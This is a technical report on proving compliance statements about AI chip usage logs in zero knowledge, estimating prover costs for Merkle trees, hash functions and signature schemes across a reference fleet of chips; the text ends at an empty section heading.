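# Proving Statements over AI Chip Usage Logs in Zero Knowledge: Cost and Readiness

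## Usage records, zero-knowledge proofs and where the prover's work goes

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without showing them the data that make it true. The idea dates from the 1980s, and blockchains now use closely related methods to check large batches of transactions. The same methods could check the logs of AI chips. Several governments have tied AI rules to the amount of computation that goes into a model. Chip logs are the natural evidence of that amount, but operators have good reasons not to hand them over.

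A reference fleet of 100,000 chips, each writing one log entry a minute, produces 144 million entries a day. The operator claims that the counters in those entries sum to less than an agreed limit, and that nobody has left out or altered an entry. Anyone with the log could check the total by adding up the counters. But the log also shows when a training run started, how many chips it occupied and how often it crashed, and a competitor or a rival state would learn a good deal from that. So the operator would rather send a short proof in place of the log. Whether it can do so depends mostly on how much computation the proof takes to produce.

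### The records, and who wants them checked

A usage record contains the chip's identity, a time interval, a counter of the work done in that interval, and data, typically a digital signature, that binds the entry to the chip. These records are small enough that storing them is not difficult. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside the AI chip and tallies floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary arithmetic steps of AI training. Each source in the tally takes 28 bytes, 16 for an identifier and 12 for the count, so a million sources fit in roughly 30 megabytes. At 28 bytes a record, the reference fleet would write about 4 gigabytes a day before signatures.

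Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) introduced the idea of logging chip activity for an outside inspector. Firmware would interrupt each chip at random moments, copy the neural network's weights from its memory and keep a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that is practically impossible to match with different data. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and ask the operator to account for each hash. The log therefore holds fingerprints of models rather than counters, but an inspector could still use it to work out total training compute, which is first on Shavit's list of things to infer from the log. Shavit calls the operator the prover. The verifier is a domestic regulator or, under an international agreement, another government or an international body. The prover may well want to cheat, but only if it can still appear compliant.

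Shavit dismissed cryptographic methods for proving training as too inefficient for large runs. A sum over counters is a far smaller statement to prove than a training run, so these methods are worth reconsidering for usage logs.

Demand for such checks has since grown. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, but that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking the figures developers report. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that every AI company keep a database of all the compute it uses, recording each workload's GPU-hours and a description. The public would see only a summary, so somebody would have to check it against the database.

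A proof over a usage log does not show that the log is accurate. If a counter records only half the work, the proof still verifies. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research and development; Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but its counters sit behind firmware interfaces and are used for debugging, not enforcement. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes counters that can only go up among the components of a trustworthy meter.

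### Commitments, and what a proof guarantees

The verifier must hold a commitment to the log before the operator knows what it will want to prove. A commitment is a short value that fixes a set of data without revealing it. For logs, the usual choice is a Merkle root. With four records, the operator hashes each record, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results together to get the root. Changing one digit of one record changes the root. To show that a particular record is under the root, the operator supplies the record and the neighboring hash at each level below the root, which means two hashes for four records and log₂ N for N records.

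If a record can take only a few values, anyone can recover it from a plain hash by hashing every candidate and comparing, so each record needs some random padding before it is hashed. The root fixes the contents of the log but doesn't show that the log is complete. To detect missing records, the verifier needs a roster of chips and a rule that the log has a record for every chip in every minute, with a zero if the chip was idle.

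The root, the roster and the limit are public. The records are the witness, the private data from which the prover builds the proof. The master's thesis *Design and Implementation of a Toy STARK-Based Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machine* (Rudnevkii, 2026) gives the standard definitions of the two basic guarantees. Completeness with error δ means that the verifier accepts an honest prover's true claim with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness with error ε means that no cheating strategy gets a false claim accepted with probability above ε. The textbook definition requires only that both errors be at most one third, because repeating the protocol shrinks them. In practice soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power, and the proof is then called an argument. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies these definitions to an AI developer proving claims to an auditor, where soundness means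 that the developer cannot swap in model weights it never committed to.

Plain soundness is almost useless for a committed log, because it guarantees only that some log with the committed root and a low total exists. A root is typically 256 bits long and a log runs to billions of bits, so a great many possible logs share any given root, and some of them surely have a low total. The verifier needs knowledge soundness, which *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Lavin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines as the guarantee that a prover who convinces the verifier knows a valid witness. The witness here is a log, and since nobody can feasibly find a second log with the same root, the log the operator knows must be the original.

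A proof is zero-knowledge if, apart from the fact that the claim is true, the verifier learns nothing it could not have produced by itself without the witness. A proof can be short and sound without having this property. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof that a computation was done correctly. Checking it takes much less work than repeating the computation, but it may reveal the witness. Blockchain developers often need only short proofs and apply the label "zk" to systems that hide nothing. a16z crypto's *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)* warns that someone could deploy such a library where privacy is critical. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *zkEVM Security Overview* (2026), privacy would add both complexity and prover work. GitLab's *RISC Zero zkVM notes on zero-knowledge* (2024) carries a notice that RISC Zero and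 several other systems did not meet the requirements for zero knowledge, even though it had been one of RISC Zero's design goals from the start. A chip operator needs zero knowledge because the whole reason for using such a proof is to hide the log.

### A proof over four records

Suppose one chip logs four minutes, with counters 3, 5, 2 and 4, and the limit is 20. The prover works in a finite field, here the numbers 0 to 96 with arithmetic modulo 97, so 96 + 2 = 1. Real systems use far larger fields, but the steps below otherwise follow the method in Rudnevkii's thesis. The prover first fills in a table with one row per record.

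| Minute t | Counter c | Running sum s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 |

Then it writes the claim as equations called constraints. The minute starts at 1 and rises by 1 with each row, so no record is missing. The running sum starts at the first counter, and each later sum equals the previous sum plus the current counter.

Proving that the total is less than 20 takes more care, because the elements of a finite field are not ordered. Here 96 behaves like −1, so an operator could lower its total by entering 96 as a counter. To prevent this, the prover splits each counter into three bits and shows that b(b − 1) = 0 for each bit b, which confines the counter to the range 0 to 7. It then writes 19 minus the total, 19 − 14 = 5, in five bits in the same way, which is possible only if the total is at most 19.

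Next the columns become polynomials. The prover labels the rows 1, 22, 96 and 75, which are successive powers of 22 modulo 97, and finds for each column the polynomial of degree below four that takes the column's values at those labels:

c(X) = 52 + 19X + 96X² + 30X³

s(X) = 33 + 7X + 22X² + 38X³

Multiplying a label by 75 gives the label one row back. The rule for the running sum therefore amounts to the claim that

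P(X) = (X − 1) · (s(X) − s(75X) − c(X))

is zero at all four labels, where the factor X − 1 switches the rule off in the first row. A polynomial is zero at all four labels exactly when X⁴ − 1 divides it. Here P(X) = 45 · (X⁴ − 1), so the quotient is 45. With an error in any later row of the running sum, the division would leave a remainder. One division has replaced a check on every row.

The prover now commits to its polynomials. It evaluates them at sixteen new points, distinct from the four labels, and hashes the resulting rows into a Merkle tree separate from the one over the log. It sends the root along with the quotient. The extra points make cheating easier to detect because two different polynomials of degree three agree in at most three places, so changing one row of the table changes almost every row of the extended version.

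The verifier names a random point, say 5, only after that. The prover opens c(5) = 89, s(5) = 33 and s(75 · 5) = 5, with the hashes that tie them to the root. The verifier computes 4 · (33 − 5 − 89) and 45 · (5⁴ − 1) and finds that both are 47 modulo 97. A prover with a wrong running sum could pass at no more than four of the sixteen points, whatever quotient it had sent, and checking a few more random points makes its chance of passing negligible. For the remaining constraints, the verifier supplies random weights, and the prover uses them to combine all the equations into one weighted sum, so that a single quotient covers everything.

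The prover might still have filled its tree with numbers that don't come from a low-degree polynomial. A test called FRI rules this out. In each round, the prover uses a fresh random number to merge the values in pairs, then commits to the resulting list, which is half as long. It stops when the remaining polynomial is small enough to send in full. The verifier spot-checks a few positions in every round.

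The protocol so far requires the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this back-and-forth by replacing each random challenge from the verifier with a hash of everything the prover has sent up to that point. The prover cannot steer the challenges toward convenient values, because it has to fix its commitments before it learns them. The result is a file that any verifier can check at any time. However, a dishonest prover can now try out commitments in private, as many times as its computing power allows, whereas a live verifier would see the failed attempts.

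The proof as described also leaks information about the counters. The opened value 89 comes from the operator's counter polynomial, and four such values determine the polynomial and therefore all four counters. Adding a random multiple of X⁴ − 1 to each column before committing fixes this. It leaves the values at the four rows unchanged and randomizes the values elsewhere, but makes the polynomials slightly longer.

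Nothing yet connects the table to the log, so the prover could have invented the counters. The prover must also show that the counters are the ones under the log's Merkle root, which means expressing all seven hashes of that tree as constraints. This step takes the most work. Rudnevkii cites an optimized circuit for SHA-256, a standard hash function, with 26,155 gates. At one circuit per hash, the tree needs about 183,000 gates, compared with about thirty equations for the minutes, the sums and the bits. Signatures on the records would add more.

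### What grows with the log

*Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) divides a prover's work into two main tasks: committing to data and proving that the committed data is well-formed. Both tasks grow with the log. Doubling the number of records doubles the number of rows to fill in, extend and hash, and the number of log hashes to prove. The work of converting the data into polynomials slightly more than doubles. *Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines*, a Stanford lecture (Guibas, 2025), gives the work of proving a table as its height times its width and notes that the prover's memory use grows with the length of the computation. To limit memory use, provers split long computations into pieces and combine the partial proofs into one.

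The verifier's work grows slowly as the table gets larger. An opening in the toy example takes four hashes, because the tree has sixteen leaves. A day of the reference fleet, at one row per record, fills a table of 2²⁸ rows after padding to a power of two. An opening takes thirty hashes once that table is extended fourfold, as in the toy example. The number of FRI rounds grows just as slowly.

### The families of proof systems

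The toy proof is a STARK, which commits by hashing. (A non-interactive STARK also meets the definition of a SNARK.) Groth16 and PLONK instead commit with points on elliptic curves, and their verifiers check the result with an operation called a pairing. Their provers spend most of their time on multi-scalar multiplication, which means multiplying each point in a long list by its own number and adding the results. a16z crypto counts four of these operations for Groth16, each with as many points as the circuit has multiplication gates, and eleven for PLONK, each with as many points as the circuit has gates of any kind. One of Groth16's four uses a slower group, so together they take about as long as five or six ordinary ones. Groth16 is therefore faster on the same simple circuit, although PLONK can express some computations in far fewer gates.

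Sum-check systems are named after a protocol that proves a sum, which is what an operator wants to prove. The prover numbers the four records with two bits, so that c(0,0) = 3, c(0,1) = 5, c(1,0) = 2 and c(1,1) = 4, and extends c to a polynomial that is linear in each variable. It claims a total of 14 and sends g(x) = c(x,0) + c(x,1), which equals 8 − 2x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 8 + 6 = 14 and picks a random value for x, and the two repeat the step for the second bit. After two rounds, the claim about four records has been reduced to a claim about a single value of c, which the prover opens from its commitment. A day of the reference fleet would take 28 rounds. The verifier also learns from 8 − 2x that the first two records add up to 8, and an introduction from ZKProof (2020) accordingly warns that sum-check by itself is not zero-knowledge. Sum-check is attractive for its speed,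 and Thaler's survey argues that the fastest provers use it to commit to less data.

| Family | Setup | Proof size | Main work for the prover | Resists quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 (pairings) | Secret, new for each circuit | Constant | 4 multi-scalar multiplications over the multiplication gates | No |
| PLONK (pairings) | Secret, one for all circuits up to a set size | Constant | 11 multi-scalar multiplications over all gates | No |
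| STARKs (hashes) | No secret | Larger, grows slowly with the log | Hashing and polynomial conversion over a large table | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Sum-check systems | Depends on the commitment scheme | At least logarithmic | Sum-check rounds, and commitments to less data | Depends on the commitment scheme |

The setup column matters more between governments than in most applications. Groth16 and PLONK need public parameters derived from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps the secret may be able to forge proofs. Lavin and colleagues explain that a joint ceremony solves this as long as one participant is honest and destroys its share. Each treaty party could take part and would then need to trust only itself, but with Groth16 they would have to repeat the ceremony whenever the statement changed. The main advantage of the pairing-based systems, constant proof size, matters less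 here than on a blockchain, which has to store its proofs indefinitely. A regulator receives perhaps one proof a day and can accept a larger file.

For privacy, quantum computers are a weaker reason to avoid pairings than the table suggests. Groth16 hides the logs without relying on any hard mathematical problem, so a future quantum computer could not extract them from old proofs. It could forge new proofs, however, so an agreement meant to last for decades would still have to change proof systems before such a machine arrived.

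## Counting the records and the cryptographic operations

The amount of proving work depends first on how many chips there are and how often each one writes a record. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

records per day = number of chips × 86,400 / interval in seconds

For the reference fleet of 100,000 chips, going from hourly to per-second records multiplies the count by 3,600.

| Interval | Records a day | Records a second, on average | Data a day at 28 bytes a record |
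|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.4 million | 28 | 67 megabytes |
| 1 minute | 144 million | 1,667 | 4 gigabytes |
| 1 second | 8.64 billion | 100,000 | 242 gigabytes |

The prover has to keep up with new records, which arrive continuously. If it takes 25 hours to process each day of records, it falls further behind every day. To keep up with one-minute records, it must process at least 1,667 records per second.

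The formula also covers logs that hold something other than counters, such as weight snapshots. Shavit uses an average of 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, or one every ten days. At that rate, the reference fleet would write only 10,000 records a day.

### What data centers already record

Operators sample their chips far more often than once an hour, mostly to find faults and idle hardware. NVIDIA's monitoring software, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), supports at most one reading every 100 milliseconds. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) sampled a university cluster of 319 GPUs at that rate in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*. Their tool used about 1% of one processor core per server and wrote 1.5 gigabytes per server per day. Collecting this data takes few resources, but the reference fleet would produce 86 billion samples a day, and nobody would want to prove statements about all of them.

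Research computing centers mostly sample at intervals of seconds. The academic cluster in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) keeps one sample per GPU per second. The Polaris supercomputer samples every five seconds, according to *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025). Perlmutter, another supercomputer, samples every ten seconds, and only the administrators can change the interval, according to *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025). For a usage log, that restriction would not reassure a verifier, because the administrators work for the prover.

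Large commercial AI fleets take readings even less often. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA reads production GPUs every 30 seconds. This is also the default in NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter*, the tool that passes DCGM readings to other monitoring systems. The hardware averages the activity of the tensor cores, the matrix units that do nearly all AI arithmetic, over at most 30 seconds, so readings taken further apart don't properly cover the whole interval. NVIDIA's *Configuration* page for its fleet-monitoring agent lists a default interval of one minute for sending the data onward, with an allowed range of one second to 24 hours.

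A one-minute record built from two 30-second readings would therefore fit existing practice. Per-second records are feasible too, but they would make the proof about sixty times larger and add almost nothing to a claim about total compute.

Fleet telemetry usually reports how busy the arithmetic units were, which has to be converted into FLOPs. Pedersen and colleagues multiply tensor-core activity by the ratio of the current clock speed to the maximum. An H100 running at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic does 989 trillion FLOPs a second. At 25% of that, the average they measured over 608 training jobs, it does about 15 quadrillion a minute. The same activity in 8-bit arithmetic represents twice as many operations, so either the record must include the number format or the rule must limit busy cycles instead of FLOPs.

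Taking the figure from the training software would be easier but much less reliable. In one 288-GPU job, Pedersen and colleagues found that the software reported 54% utilization while the hardware counters measured 26%, because the software's formula did not fit the model's architecture. Some hardware metrics are also unsuitable. Sheinberg and colleagues showed that the utilization figure from NVIDIA's standard command-line tool can read 100% when a job occupies only one of an A100's 108 processing blocks. With that metric, an honest operator would use up its limit on work it never did.

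### The operations in the statement

For n records a day, the statement "these records come from our chips, none is missing, and the counters sum to less than the limit" has the following parts.

| Operation | How many | Reference fleet, one-minute records |
|---|---|---|
| Hash each record | n | 144 million |
| Hash each inner node of the Merkle tree | n − 1 | 144 million |
| Check a signature | One per record or per batch | 100,000 to 144 million |
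| Check that the counter is in range | n | 144 million |
| Add the counter to the running sum | n | 144 million |
| Check that no record is missing | n | 144 million |
| Compare the total with the limit | 1 | 1 |

The check for missing records extends the one in the four-record example. The prover sorts the table by chip and then by minute. Each row is then followed by the same chip's next minute or, if it is the chip's last minute of the day, by the first minute of the next chip on the roster.

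Sorting also reduces the work of looking up keys. To check a signature, the prover needs the chip's public key and must show that the key is on the roster. If the roster is a Merkle tree of 100,000 keys, each lookup takes 17 hashes. Repeating the lookup for every record would add 2.4 billion hashes a day, more than eight times the number needed for the log's own tree. In the sorted table, the prover looks up each key only once, at the start of that chip's rows, which adds only 1.7 million hashes a day.

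Raw FLOP counts cause a small complication because they can overflow the fields that many fast proof systems use. An H100 at full speed does about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs in a minute, which takes 56 bits to store, and a day's total for the whole fleet takes 83. In a field of 31 or 64 bits, that total would wrap around and come out too small. Counting in trillions of FLOPs reduces the two numbers to 16 and 43 bits, with negligible loss of precision. A system with a 31-bit field still has to split the total into two pieces.

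Each record now needs about twenty equations: 16 for the bits of its counter, one to recombine them, one for the addition and about two for the order of the rows. Its two hashes take more than 52,000 gates with the SHA-256 circuit from the four-record example, so the arithmetic that the regulator cares about is less than 0.1% of the hashing. Hash functions designed for proofs reduce the difference, but the hashing is still larger than the arithmetic.

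Nearly all of the prover's work goes into showing that the right numbers were added, and very little goes into adding them. The hashes don't prevent an operator from committing to an invented log, so the prover also has to check the chips' signatures inside the proof. One signature check usually takes far more work than one hash, so the number of signatures can easily determine the total work.

### How often the chips sign

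The obvious design has each chip sign every record, which gives the reference fleet 144 million signatures a day.

A chip can also sign in batches by keeping a hash chain. Each minute it hashes the new record together with the previous hash, so the latest hash commits to every record so far. Once an hour it signs the latest hash. For each hour of a chip's log, the proof recomputes sixty hashes and checks one signature. The fleet needs 2.4 million signatures a day, or 100,000 if each chip signs once a day.

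The chain also reduces the number of hashes. The signed hash can be a leaf in the fleet's Merkle tree, so the tree needs one leaf per signature instead of one per record. Suppose, for illustration, that checking a signature takes as much work as computing 100 hashes.

| Design | Signatures a day | Hashes a day | Total work, in hashes | Unsigned records a reset can destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every record signed | 144 million | 288 million | 14.7 billion | Up to a minute's worth |
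| One signature per chip per hour | 2.4 million | 146 million | 386 million | Up to an hour's worth |
| One signature per chip per day | 100,000 | 144 million | 154 million | Up to a day's worth |

Signing hourly instead of once per record cuts the work by a factor of 38. Signing daily instead of hourly cuts it by only another factor of 2.5, because with hourly signatures most of the work is already hashing. The move from hourly to daily saves more if each signature takes more computation.

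With a chain, to open a single record from early in the hour, the operator has to supply all the later ones too, unless the chip first hashes each record separately, which brings back the second hash. A small tree per chip also needs a second hash per record but keeps single openings short. The tree-based log in Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* handles over 1,750 events a second, slightly more than the reference fleet produces, but proving statements about a log is much slower than keeping it.

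Other logging systems commonly sign records in batches. In the syslog-sign standard, which Kelsey wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force, one signature covers the hashes of many earlier messages. CloudTrail, which records account activity for Amazon's cloud division, AWS, is close to the hourly design. Every hour, it signs a digest that contains the hash of each new log file and the signature of the previous digest. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, the service delivers a digest even for an hour with no activity, so a deleted digest leaves a visible gap.

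According to AWS's documentation, when a customer switches validation off and on again, CloudTrail starts a new chain with no link to the old one. A chip operator could deliberately exploit a similar gap by resetting a chip 59 minutes into every hour and reporting a crash. The roster would show that 59 records are missing but not whether the chip was working at the time. To prevent this, the chip could keep its chain in memory that survives a reset. Under Shavit's stricter option for snapshots, the chip sends each signed hash to a server that the verifier trusts and stops working until the server acknowledges it. A less demanding rule would be to count every missing minute as if the chip had run at top speed, so the operator would gain nothing by losing records.

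Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service that includes NVIDIA's agent, is the closest commercial product to the daily design. By default, it exports telemetry once a minute and collects a signed statement from each GPU every 24 hours. As NVIDIA describes the service, the GPU's credentials sign integrity measurements, which show that its firmware and configuration are genuine. The signature does not cover the usage figures, which come from software on a host computer that the operator controls. Only NVIDIA's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support the signed statements.

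Producing 100,000 signatures a day is therefore realistic, but no product described here produces signed usage records yet. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough.

### Summing on the chip

A chip could go further by adding up its own counters and writing one signed total a day. The fleet would produce 100,000 records, and the proof would need about 200,000 hashes and 100,000 signature checks. Using the same illustrative conversion from signature checks to hashes, the total work is equivalent to about 10 million hashes, a fifteenth of what the least demanding design above requires.

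The verifier gives up some protection in return. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists a running total of each GPU's energy use that resets to zero whenever the driver reloads. If the compute total did the same, an operator could erase nearly a whole day of usage by reloading the driver just before midnight. With signed minute records, a reload would erase at most one minute. To prevent the larger loss, the compute total would have to persist through reloads, resets and power cuts.

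Daily totals also rule out statements about timing within a day, such as that at most 20,000 chips were busy at once. Nor could an operator prove that a particular training run stayed under a limit if the same chips served other jobs that day. Minute records also lose some timing detail. Sheinberg and colleagues recorded a job on 16 GPUs, probably AI training, in which the chips went idle for one second in every seven over twelve hours. A one-minute average hides that pattern, which might have helped an inspector recognize the job.

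A verifier would probably worry most about losing the ability to check the logs against independent instruments. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) checked the power figures reported by GPUs against rack-level meter readings from the cloud company Nebius, taken at intervals of 20 seconds and one minute. With minute records, a verifier could make the same comparison and notice a rack that draws full power while its chips are logged as idle. With only daily totals, two hours of underreporting would leave a discrepancy of a few percent of the day's energy, which is easy to attribute to cooling or measurement error.

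Much of this is recoverable if the chip signs both its total and the root of a small Merkle tree over its minute records each day. The daily proof uses only the totals. The operator stores the minute records and reveals them, or proves something about them, when the verifier has a reason to ask. The chip computes the tree outside the zero-knowledge proof, so the daily proof doesn't include those hashes. The verifier has to trust the chip to add correctly, but it already trusts the chip to count. This looks like the best tradeoff for a plain limit on total compute. For any claim about timing or a single training run, the prover must use the minute records, up to 144 million for each day the claim covers.

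## Choosing the hash function and the signature scheme

To prove a day of minute records from the reference fleet, the operator has to prove up to 288 million hashes and between 100,000 and 144 million signature checks. The work for each depends on the algorithm. SHA-256 takes roughly a hundred times as much proving work as Poseidon, a family of hash functions designed for proof systems, even though an ordinary processor computes SHA-256 much faster. The differences in proving work between signature schemes are even larger.

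### Where the constraints arise

SHA-256 reads its input in blocks of 64 bytes. To mix one block into the hash, a step known as a compression, it updates eight 32-bit words, a to h, in 64 rounds. Each round computes

T₁ = h + Σ₁(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K + W

T₂ = Σ₀(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

The new a is T₁ + T₂, the new e is d + T₁, and the other words move along one place. K is a constant and W comes from the input. Σ₀ and Σ₁ each rotate a word by three different amounts and XOR the results. Ch uses each bit of e to choose between the bits of f and g, and Maj takes the majority of three bits. The additions drop any carry beyond 32 bits.

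A prime field has only addition and multiplication, so the prover must supply every 32-bit word as separate bits. The XOR of two bits becomes x + y − 2xy, which takes one multiplication. In R1CS, a common format for constraints, each constraint contains one multiplication and any number of additions. Rotations add no constraints because they only relabel bits.

| Part of one SHA-256 round | Constraints |
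|---|---|
| Σ₀ and Σ₁, two XORs per bit in each | 128 |
| Ch, one multiplication per bit | 32 |
| Maj, two multiplications per bit | 64 |
| New a and new e, 35 bits each with carries, plus one equation each to recombine them | 72 |
| Total | 296 |

The 64 rounds take about 19,000 constraints, and preparing the W words takes another 7,200. The total of about 26,000 is close to the 26,155-gate circuit used earlier for the four-record log.

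Poseidon2, the newer member of the Poseidon family, never splits anything into bits. *ZK-ACE* (2026), a proposal for authorizing blockchain accounts, specifies a version that works on sixteen 31-bit field elements. Each round adds a constant to each element, raises the sum to the fifth power and mixes the results with fixed weights. For example, take a smaller round on two elements, 3 and 5, in the 97-element field from the earlier example. Adding the constants 2 and 1 gives 5 and 6. Squaring 5 gives 25, squaring again gives 43, and multiplying by 5 gives 21, so a fifth power takes three multiplications. The fifth power of 6 is 16. Mixing the two results as 2 · 21 + 16 and 21 + 2 · 16 gives 58 and 53, and adds no constraints.

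The full-size version applies the fifth power to all sixteen elements in eight rounds and to one element in another fourteen. That makes 142 fifth powers, or 426 constraints, about one sixtieth of the SHA-256 count. The difference doubles in a Merkle tree, because two 32-byte hashes fill a SHA-256 block exactly and the mandatory padding needs a second block, while Poseidon2 takes in both hashes at once.

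*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) estimates about 75 constraints per Poseidon compression and about 7,500 per SHA-256 compression. Both figures are lower than the R1CS counts, probably because the paper's zkVM allows richer constraints than a single multiplication, but SHA-256 still needs about a hundred times as many constraints as Poseidon. The estimates are rough, since the paper also gives 1,500 constraints for a Merkle path with 30 levels, which is 50 per level rather than 75.

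Constraint counts are useful for comparing operations within one proof system but are a poor guide to proving time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that a GPU proves about a million constraints a second, which would be about 13,000 Poseidon hashes a second. Specialized provers far exceed that rate on an ordinary CPU.

### Measured hashing rates

*Benchmark Hash in SNARK* compares several provers on a desktop Intel i9-13900K limited to four threads. The rates below are for the largest batch each prover completed within 64 gigabytes of memory. The last column applies them to the fleet's 288 million daily hashes.

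| Hash | Prover | Hashes a second | Provable security | Time for a day's hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon2 | Plonky3 | 780,000 | Below 128 bits | 6 minutes |
| Poseidon2 | Stwo | 429,000 | Below 128 bits | 11 minutes |
| BLAKE2s | Stwo | 13,400 | Below 128 bits | 6 hours |
| BLAKE3 | Plonky3 | 10,600 | Below 128 bits | 7.6 hours |
| Keccak | Hashcaster | 30,000 | 100 bits | 2.7 hours |
| Keccak | Binius | 3,000 | 100 bits | 27 hours |
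| Keccak | Plonky3 | 1,600 | Below 128 bits | 50 hours |

The benchmark does not include SHA-256, which is bit-oriented like Keccak and the BLAKE functions. Memory use follows the same pattern as speed. Plonky3 needed 42 gigabytes for 65,536 Keccak hashes and 1.4 gigabytes for a million Poseidon2 hashes. These figures are best cases for a log, since the benchmark proves separate hashes with fixed inputs and does not link them into a tree.

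Hashcaster and Binius have an advantage on Keccak because they use binary fields, where addition is XOR. XORs therefore add no work for the prover, and the remaining work comes mainly from AND operations. In BLAKE3, the ANDs come from the carries in its additions. *PoSME* (2026) counts 7,168 AND gates in a BLAKE3 compression, whereas a prime-field system needs about 32 range-check constraints for every 32-bit operation, including XORs. With Hashcaster, Keccak's disadvantage against the fastest Poseidon2 prover falls from nearly 500-fold to 26-fold.

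The *Benchmarks Report* (2026) tested 15 systems on SHA-256, using an Apple M1 with 16 gigabytes of memory. Binius64, a newer version of Binius, proved the hash of a 2,048-byte message in 103 milliseconds. A message of that length takes 33 compressions, so Binius64 proved about 320 compressions a second. The next fastest system, Spartan2, took 523 milliseconds.

Larger batches would probably take less time per record, because most of the time spent on a small proof is fixed overhead. In Starknet's *Overview of zkVM and Proof Systems*, doubling the message from 256 to 512 bytes raised the proving time of SP1, a zkVM from the company Succinct, only from 12.7 to 13.2 seconds. Multiplying the time for one small proof by the number of records would therefore greatly overstate the time needed for a batch.

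The fast systems also lack security properties that a chip operator needs. Seven of the 15 in the *Benchmarks Report* do not hide the witness, and six offer only 96 to 100 bits of security. Only ProveKit and Ligetron combine zero knowledge, resistance to quantum computers and 128-bit security. Ligetron took about fifty times as long as Binius64 on the SHA-256 test.

Lookup tables also reduce the work of proving bit operations. The prover publishes a table of, say, the XOR of every pair of 8-bit numbers, and shows that each of its own XORs appears there. A 32-bit XOR then takes four lookups instead of 32 single-bit constraints. Jolt, a zkVM built around lookups, proved the hash of the 256-byte message in Starknet's comparison in 1.7 seconds. Some newer hash functions are designed to use small tables. *BenX* (2026) finds these the fastest of the proof-friendly hashes in ordinary software, but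 they are efficient to prove only in systems that support lookups.

### Signature checks

ECDSA, the most widely used elliptic-curve signature, is awkward to prove because its arithmetic uses a different prime from the proof system's. Checking a signature involves multiplying points on a curve, which takes a few thousand multiplications modulo a 256-bit prime. The proof system's prime often has only 31 bits, so the prover splits every number into at least nine pieces. Each multiplication then becomes 81 or more smaller ones, followed by carries and range checks. *ZK-ACE* cites a published ECDSA circuit with about 1.5 million constraints.

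In a zkVM, the program can run ordinary signature-checking code. *zk-X509* (Bak, 2026) did this with SP1 to prove ownership of existing digital certificates. Each additional check on the standard curve P-256 took about 3.9 million cycles. Three checks on P-384, a larger curve, took 47.8 million, or about 16 million each. Bak recommends P-384 only where policy requires it, as the US government's CNSA suite of algorithms does. A treaty might well require it too, and checking signatures would then take about four times as many cycles.

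Ed25519 is unlikely to help much. Its curve is faster than P-256 on a processor, but the proof still has to represent 256-bit numbers in a small field. Its SHA-512 hash adds about 67,000 constraints, counted the same way as for SHA-256, which is small compared with the curve arithmetic.

A quantum computer could forge all of these signatures. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (Sie, 2026) notes that devices installed today may still be signing when that becomes possible, but that records given a trusted timestamp before then stay protected. Chips that operators replace every few years are less exposed than the farm cameras in Sie's example, but a long agreement would eventually need another signature scheme.

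The lattice scheme ML-DSA, standardized by the US agency NIST, is the obvious replacement. It signs quickly, but *ZK-ACE* estimates that checking a signature takes at least 2 million constraints in the smallest version and 4 million in the next. It did not build either circuit. A check multiplies polynomials with 256 coefficients modulo 8,380,417, which again is not the prime that most proof systems use. It also expands each public key into a matrix, which takes about 80 Keccak permutations. *ZK-ACE* does not list these permutations among the main sources of constraints, so its estimate may be low. Sie describes an Ethereum proposal that stores the keys already expanded, at 20,512 bytes each. A verifier could store the keys in the chip roster the same way.

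Hash-based signatures use only hashes. The signer hashes each of several secret numbers repeatedly, and the ends of these chains form the public key. A signature reveals one value partway along each chain, at positions that depend on the message, and the verifier hashes each value to the end of its chain. Each key can sign only once, so a Merkle tree combines many of them under one long-lived public key. In a typical setting of LMS, a NIST-approved scheme, verifying a signature takes about 500 hashes. With SHA-256, that means about 13 million constraints, nearly nine times as many as ECDSA. Poseidon2 would reduce this to about 213,000, a seventh of the ECDSA count, but the standards don't include it.

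They also require the chip to keep a count of the keys it has used, because signing twice with the same key can allow forgeries. Restoring a backup or losing power can roll the count back. Sie recommends using a hardware counter that only goes up and skipping some keys after every restart. A tree with 1,024 keys lasts 2.8 years at one signature a day but only six weeks at one an hour.

### Proving many signatures at once

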